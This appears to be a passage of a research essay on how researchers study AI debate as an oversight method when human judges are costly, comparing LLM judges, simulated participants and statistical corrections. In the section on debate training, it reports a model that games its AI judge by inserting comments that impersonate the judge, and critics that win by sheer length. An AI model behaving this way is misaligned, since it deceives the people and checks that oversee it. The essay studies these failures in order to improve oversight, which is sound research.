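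Money matters more for experiments in specialised subjects. A university team with an excellent design may still be unable to pay two chemists to write and check each question. A company could help at little cost to itself. Lending an academic group 30 vetted specialists for a 40-hour week would cost about $154,000 at $128 an hour, which is less than Mercor pays contractors in two hours.

Lack of access to models affects a narrower range of studies, but can make those studies impossible. Academics can use publicly available models to write debates, as the Brown team did and as Carro and colleagues did with Claude. They can't easily obtain a company's unreleased models or a realistic sample of its users' conversations. The NYU code debates failed partly because the available models argued badly for wrong answers or refused to mislead anyone. A company with the same problem could train a model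 for the dishonest role.

Academics are furthest behind on the experiment that Irving, Christiano and Amodei originally proposed, in which AI debaters learn from human judges' decisions. It requires a model that the researchers can train, enough computing power, and new judgments as the debaters improve. If training took an illustrative 50,000 judgments, the judges alone would cost about $300,000 before allowing for exclusions. This assumes $6 per judgment, the Brown study's basic pay plus the platform fee. A university with a large grant could cover this cost and train a model with public weights, but only the companies can run the experiment on their most capable systems.

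## What do researchers do when they cannot afford enough judges, and what is lost?

The most direct substitute for a human judge is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the debate and gives the verdict. It costs very little, needs no scheduling, and retains nothing about a story after the session ends, so researchers can reuse the same question. But results from LLM judges may not hold for people, and most other substitutes have a similar problem.

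### Debate studies with LLM judges

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used models in every role, including judge, to cut costs and test ideas faster. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, covering reading, science, mathematics, logic and images, and made about 5 million calls to language models. The Brown University team's lay judges cost at least $6.50 per usable judgment. At that price, one human judgment on each of the 1,152 questions, under one protocol, would have cost about $7,500.

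Because the verdicts were so cheap, the researchers could test details that human studies usually have to fix in advance. They varied the number of rounds, whether the debaters spoke in turn or at the same time, and whether the judge saw worked examples first. Few of these changes affected accuracy. They also compared judges of four different strengths, which would be hard to arrange with people.

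Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better. So in the human experiments with hidden stories, much of the benefit may have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

Kenton and colleagues say a key uncertainty is whether people could follow and accurately judge a superhuman AI's arguments. They also suspect that their models were unusually poor at judging debates, because developers mostly train models to answer questions directly. A disappointing result could therefore reflect the judge's training rather than a weakness in debate.

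In later work, the results depended on which model did the judging. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution, and a second copy of it acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with giving the judge only the proposer's defence, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The score was macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally. In one of the three pairs that improved, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

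*When does debate help a weak judge*, the same team's plainer account, gives an example of each outcome. One task asked for a program to build a tree of *n* connected points whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, *s*. The smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample cases and accepted the program. With a critic, the judge had a specific case to check, a tree of three points with a total of 3. It worked out for itself that this was impossible, because the minimum is 5, and rejected the program.

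In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge wrote a table that included a special rule for that case, though the program had no such rule, and dismissed the objection. In that pair, the judge had checked the work in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% with one.

People also skip checks, but probably for other reasons, such as boredom or not understanding the code. So a model that summarises objections instead of checking them is a poor guide to whether the same critic would help a person.

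Training debaters takes so many verdicts that a model judge is hard to avoid. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters used in RLHF with a model. The judge voted eight times on each attempt, and the researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

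Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed high. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%.

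This is good evidence that debate can protect a weak judge during training, but the tricks that emerged were those that worked on this particular judge. A person would probably notice an answer pretending to be the judge, but might fall for other tricks. The critics also learned to win by writing at length, until the researchers capped their critiques at 150 words or fewer. Nobody knows whether human judges would need the same cap. The Brown team tested padded arguments on people, but used too few judges to settle the question.

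### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues ran the most useful test of the substitution. They gave debates on the same 100 claims to people and to models, then analysed 507 human judgments and more than 75,000 from models. The table shows accuracy before and after a session for people and for some of the models, when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

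| Judge | Protocol | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People (80) | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the people who read a debate, 19 changed from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 changed from right to wrong (p = 0.028). In consultancy, 16 changed to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, yet average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

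The human result is less secure than it looks from the headline figures. The debate group started below 50%, and people who are guessing would tend to move back towards 50% if they guessed again. This can't explain the whole change, since 35% of the judges who started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 11% of those who started out right. But 53 correct answers out of 92 is not significantly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

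The problem with the larger models was that they started at 85% or higher, probably because their training data covered these developments, so debate could do little to improve their scores. An oversight experiment needs a judge who doesn't already know the answer, and it is hard to remove knowledge from a trained model.

Carro and colleagues tried to address this by instructing some of the models to hold a false belief about the topic. People who started with the false belief improved from 20% to 44% after a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%. A team that could afford only one of these models might have concluded that debate corrects mistaken judges or makes them worse, depending on which it chose. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so some of the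 differences may come from how each model interpreted its instructions.

The team recruited about 690 human judges through Prolific, all with English as their first language and an approval rate of at least 95%. It removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Where too many participants had started with the same belief, it also removed some at random to balance the groups. It kept 507 and so excluded about 27% of its recruits, well above the 10% loss in the worked cost example. Because each person judged only one debate, the study compares models with beginners, not with trained judges like Khan's.

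Other studies found closer agreement between people and models. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge, human and model. Models given the personas of human judges were significantly more accurate than the people, who were right in 70.1% of debates. Debate also helped both the human and the model judges in Khan's study. Carro and colleagues think their results differed from Khan's because his model judges could not have known what was in a hidden story. If so, LLM judges are better stand-ins for people when the answer depends on a text the models have not seen than when it is public knowledge.

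Several members of Carro's team had used a model judge in an earlier study, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). They listed the lack of human judges among its limitations, particularly for subjective questions where a judge's existing beliefs matter.

### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a model meant to answer as a particular kind of person would, including that person's mistakes, whereas an LLM judge is meant to answer correctly. Researchers can describe a few hundred imaginary people to a model and run an experiment on them in an afternoon.

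Simulated participants often show effects in the right direction but exaggerate them. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that effect sizes in simulated participants correlated with those in people at about 0.85 in one set of studies and 0.5 in another. In both sets, the models overestimated the human effects. Depending on the model, simulations also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes a similar pattern in earlier replications, along with unusual sensitivity to topics such as race and gender.

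The 83% figure needs careful interpretation, because a small human study can miss a real effect and a large simulated sample can make a tiny difference statistically significant. It is still a bad sign for oversight research, where the question is often whether a protocol helps at all, because a positive result from a simulation that usually finds an effect is weak evidence that one exists.

Exaggerated effects also lead to human studies that are too small. Suppose debate really raises accuracy from 74% to 84%, but the estimate from a simulated pilot is 89%. A team aiming for 80% power would plan for about 100 judgments per condition instead of 260, and its real power would be about 42%. The team would probably find no significant effect and might drop a protocol that works.

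*A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) lists excessive accuracy among the known problems with simulated participants, along with sensitivity to small changes in the prompt. Oversight studies depend on realistic mistakes. If simulated judges never get tired or misread a quotation, the experiment leaves out much of what makes human oversight difficult.

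Simulations are more useful for testing the procedure. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a program. One command shows participants information, another asks them a question, and ordinary code handles everything else, such as assigning people to groups. Twelve social scientists each used the tool to rebuild a study they knew well, and they reviewed 98 places where it had flagged details as missing, unclear or contradictory. A team planning a debate experiment could use the same approach to find errors before paying anyone, such as a rule missing from the instructions or software that assigns everyone to the same side. Liu and colleagues say that simulated runs do not replace human evidence for claims about people.

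*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) suggests a more ambitious use, combining simulated answers with a small human sample. If the simulations contain real information about how people respond, giving them some weight could make the estimate more precise. The right weight depends on how well the model's answers track people's.

### Stretching a small number of human judgments

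Suppose that people judge 200 debates and get 78% right. A model judges the same 200 and gets 86% right, then judges another 1,800 and gets 84% right over the full 2,000. The model's scores suggest that the 200 debates were slightly easier than average, so the researchers could lower the human estimate from 78% to 76%. In general:

corrected accuracy = *H* + λ(*M*₂₀₀₀ − *M*₂₀₀)

Here *H* is the human accuracy on the 200 debates, *M*₂₀₀ and *M*₂₀₀₀ are the model's accuracies on the small and full sets, and λ is the weight given to the model. The example uses λ = 1. The best weight is the covariance between the human and model results divided by the variance of the model results, so it is near zero if the two are barely correlated.

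When researchers have far more model judgments than human ones, giving the model judgments the best weight multiplies the margin of error by about √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation between the human and model results. For the same margin of error, they need about half as many human judgments at a correlation of 0.7, but only 4% fewer at 0.2.

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) tried this kind of correction on workers' ratings. With a carefully chosen weight, the error was between 0.96 and 1.02 times the error from human ratings alone. At best, that saves about 8% of the human ratings, or 20 out of 260. Giving the model full weight when it correlated only weakly with people made the error up to 1.8 times as large, which would take more than three times as many human ratings to offset.

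*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a corrected LLM judge can give more precise estimates than a small human sample, especially when the model is accurate and the true proportion is close to 50%. In a debate study, the human sample used for the correction has to cover every protocol. A model may agree closely with human judges on debates but poorly on consultancies, and a correction based only on debates would then distort the comparison between the two.

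Experts are scarcer than lay judges, so researchers gain more by having a model copy their decisions. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for AI answers about the news. Senior experts explained how they assess such answers, and the team turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts then used the standards to label about 230 cited sources by type and by whether a state controlled the outlet. The team adjusted a model until its labels matched those of the two experts, then tested it on roughly 150 new sources.

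The model did well, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 for the six types of source and 0.97 for state control. A second model, built to decide whether an answer was politically neutral, scored 0.86. When the team asked two coding agents to design their own source-quality judges without expert help, those judges were much worse at spotting bad sources. Their agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the calibrated model. The agents had only a short description of the task and no labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the written standards or the labels made the difference.

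The method isn't cheap to set up. Goldfarb and colleagues spent several hundred hours interviewing experts across different subjects, and they say each field needs new experts, standards and topics. At $100 an hour, 300 hours would cost $30,000, as much as the whole answer key in the worked example. That expense makes sense for a company that needs to grade answers every day, but a university group with 100 chemistry questions would do better to pay chemists to answer them.

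A calibrated model also can't replace a lay judge, because it is meant to decide as experts would. In an oversight study, it is best suited to extending an answer key, but it inherits the experts' mistakes and hides their disagreements because each training example has only one label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which calculates how many human labels a study needs when models assist, accepts replacing human raters entirely only for well-defined, low-stakes tasks, and keeps expert ratings as the standard for safety and mental health.

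### Reusing debates and judges

Published sessions, such as the 413 from the NYU study, let researchers test a new LLM judge on debates where they already know what the human judges decided. The COVID-19 team similarly gave model judges the same claims and interventions as its human judges.

Researchers can also reuse old sessions to answer new questions. Carro and colleagues tested whether three judges voting together would do better than one without recruiting anyone new. They sorted 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 63% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%. Recruiting another 216 people would have cost well over $1,000 at the Brown study's rates. But combining the judgments left only 72 results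 to analyse, and researchers can't learn from old votes how people would behave if they knew they were part of a jury.

Kenton and colleagues used their existing sessions to study advisers who choose which answer to defend. They had already run every consultancy twice, once for each answer, so they kept the one in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen. When the model's choice was wrong, judges caught the error much more often in debate than in consultancy. This shortcut works for models because running both versions costs so little, but with human debaters it would waste half the sessions.

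Old debates, such as those GPT-4 wrote in 2023, are also weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be, and nobody can ask the debaters another question. If the transcripts are public, newer models may have been trained on them and on the answers.

Judges can be reused for longer than transcripts can. The NYU programming pilots reused Khan's judges and so avoided most of the screening and training, which would cost $350 per judge before fees in the worked story study. But experienced judges have already read some of the stories, and they may have learned that half of all consultants are lying. They also passed an earlier selection and were willing to come back, so a study that reuses them is even weaker evidence about ordinary judges.

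### Asking less of each judge

Researchers could give judges less to read instead of replacing them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no facts, that a judge must read to be sure of deciding a debate correctly.

Take a row of eight switches, and the question of whether an odd number of them are on. Switches 1, 3 and 4 are on, so the answer is yes. Alice falsely says that the number is even. The debate goes like this:

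1. Alice has to write down a running result as she goes along the row. After five switches she has correctly written "odd". Switch 6 is off, so the result should stay the same, but she writes "even" and carries on to the end.
2. Bob points to the step for switch 6.
3. The judge reads three things: Alice's result before that step ("odd"), the switch (off) and her result after it ("even"). They don't fit together, so Alice loses.

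Alice can't avoid this. If every step is correct, her final result will be "odd", which contradicts her claim, and Bob can point to that instead. If the number were even and Alice had been honest, Bob would have no mistake to find.

There are seven steps, so it takes three bits to say which one Bob chose. With the three facts at that step, the judge reads six bits in total. That is only two fewer than reading all eight switches, but the saving grows quickly with the number of switches. With a million switches, naming the step takes 20 bits and the total is 23.

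In general, if a computation has *s* steps, each combining two earlier values, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a similar reduction is possible for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. This is close to the largest reduction possible, because a judge who reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on the ones before, can reach at most 2^*q* different places. If all *n* switches matter, the judge must be able to reach every one, so *q* must be at least log₂(*n*).

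The theory assumes that the debaters can find any mistake and that the judge never misreads a step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether debates between real language models behave this way. Some questions also seem hard to divide into such steps. For example, no single line of a story proves what a character fears most. The programming example with the tree comes closer to having such steps, since the critic reduced a whole program to one small case that the judge could check.

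Even if the theory works in practice, it shortens each judgment but does not reduce the number of judgments a study needs. The story study in the worked example has 34 judges and 680 sessions of two person-hours each. If models did the debating and a judge needed only three minutes per session to check a step, the sessions would take 34 hours instead of 1,360. Screening and training would still take 340 hours, unless the simpler task also needed less preparation.

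### Are models now good enough for most of the work?

Much of the work in developing a protocol is finding faults that have little to do with human psychology. Debaters concede, repeat themselves or refuse to argue for a wrong answer, and critics win by writing too much. A model judge can expose many of these faults overnight, whereas a human pilot uses up money and questions that the judges haven't seen. Human studies are also slow, and one that takes a year, as NYU's did, may report on debaters that nobody uses any more.

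Another, more basic argument for LLM judges is that developers may use each generation of models to judge the next, as Kenton and colleagues point out in their 2026 training study. The model judge would then be the real overseer, and experiments with human judges would answer the wrong question.

But somebody still has to check whether the first model in that chain judges well. Elasky and colleagues could automate this check because their programs and puzzles had answers that a computer could verify. For a research plan or a medical recommendation, human experts have to do it. Model verdicts, however many are collected, also cannot establish how people respond to persuasive arguments, which was the question Irving and Askell raised in 2019. In Carro's study, relying on models would have produced the wrong answer to that question, or several different ones.

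Models are therefore good enough for choosing which protocols to test, but not for claiming that a protocol helps people. The final human test need not be expensive. With AI-written debates and lay judges, 520 judgments would cost less than $4,000 at the Brown study's rates. In a specialised subject, the same test would cost about $43,000 before platform fees, assuming that experts earn $100 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each judgment, and that an answer key costs $30,000.
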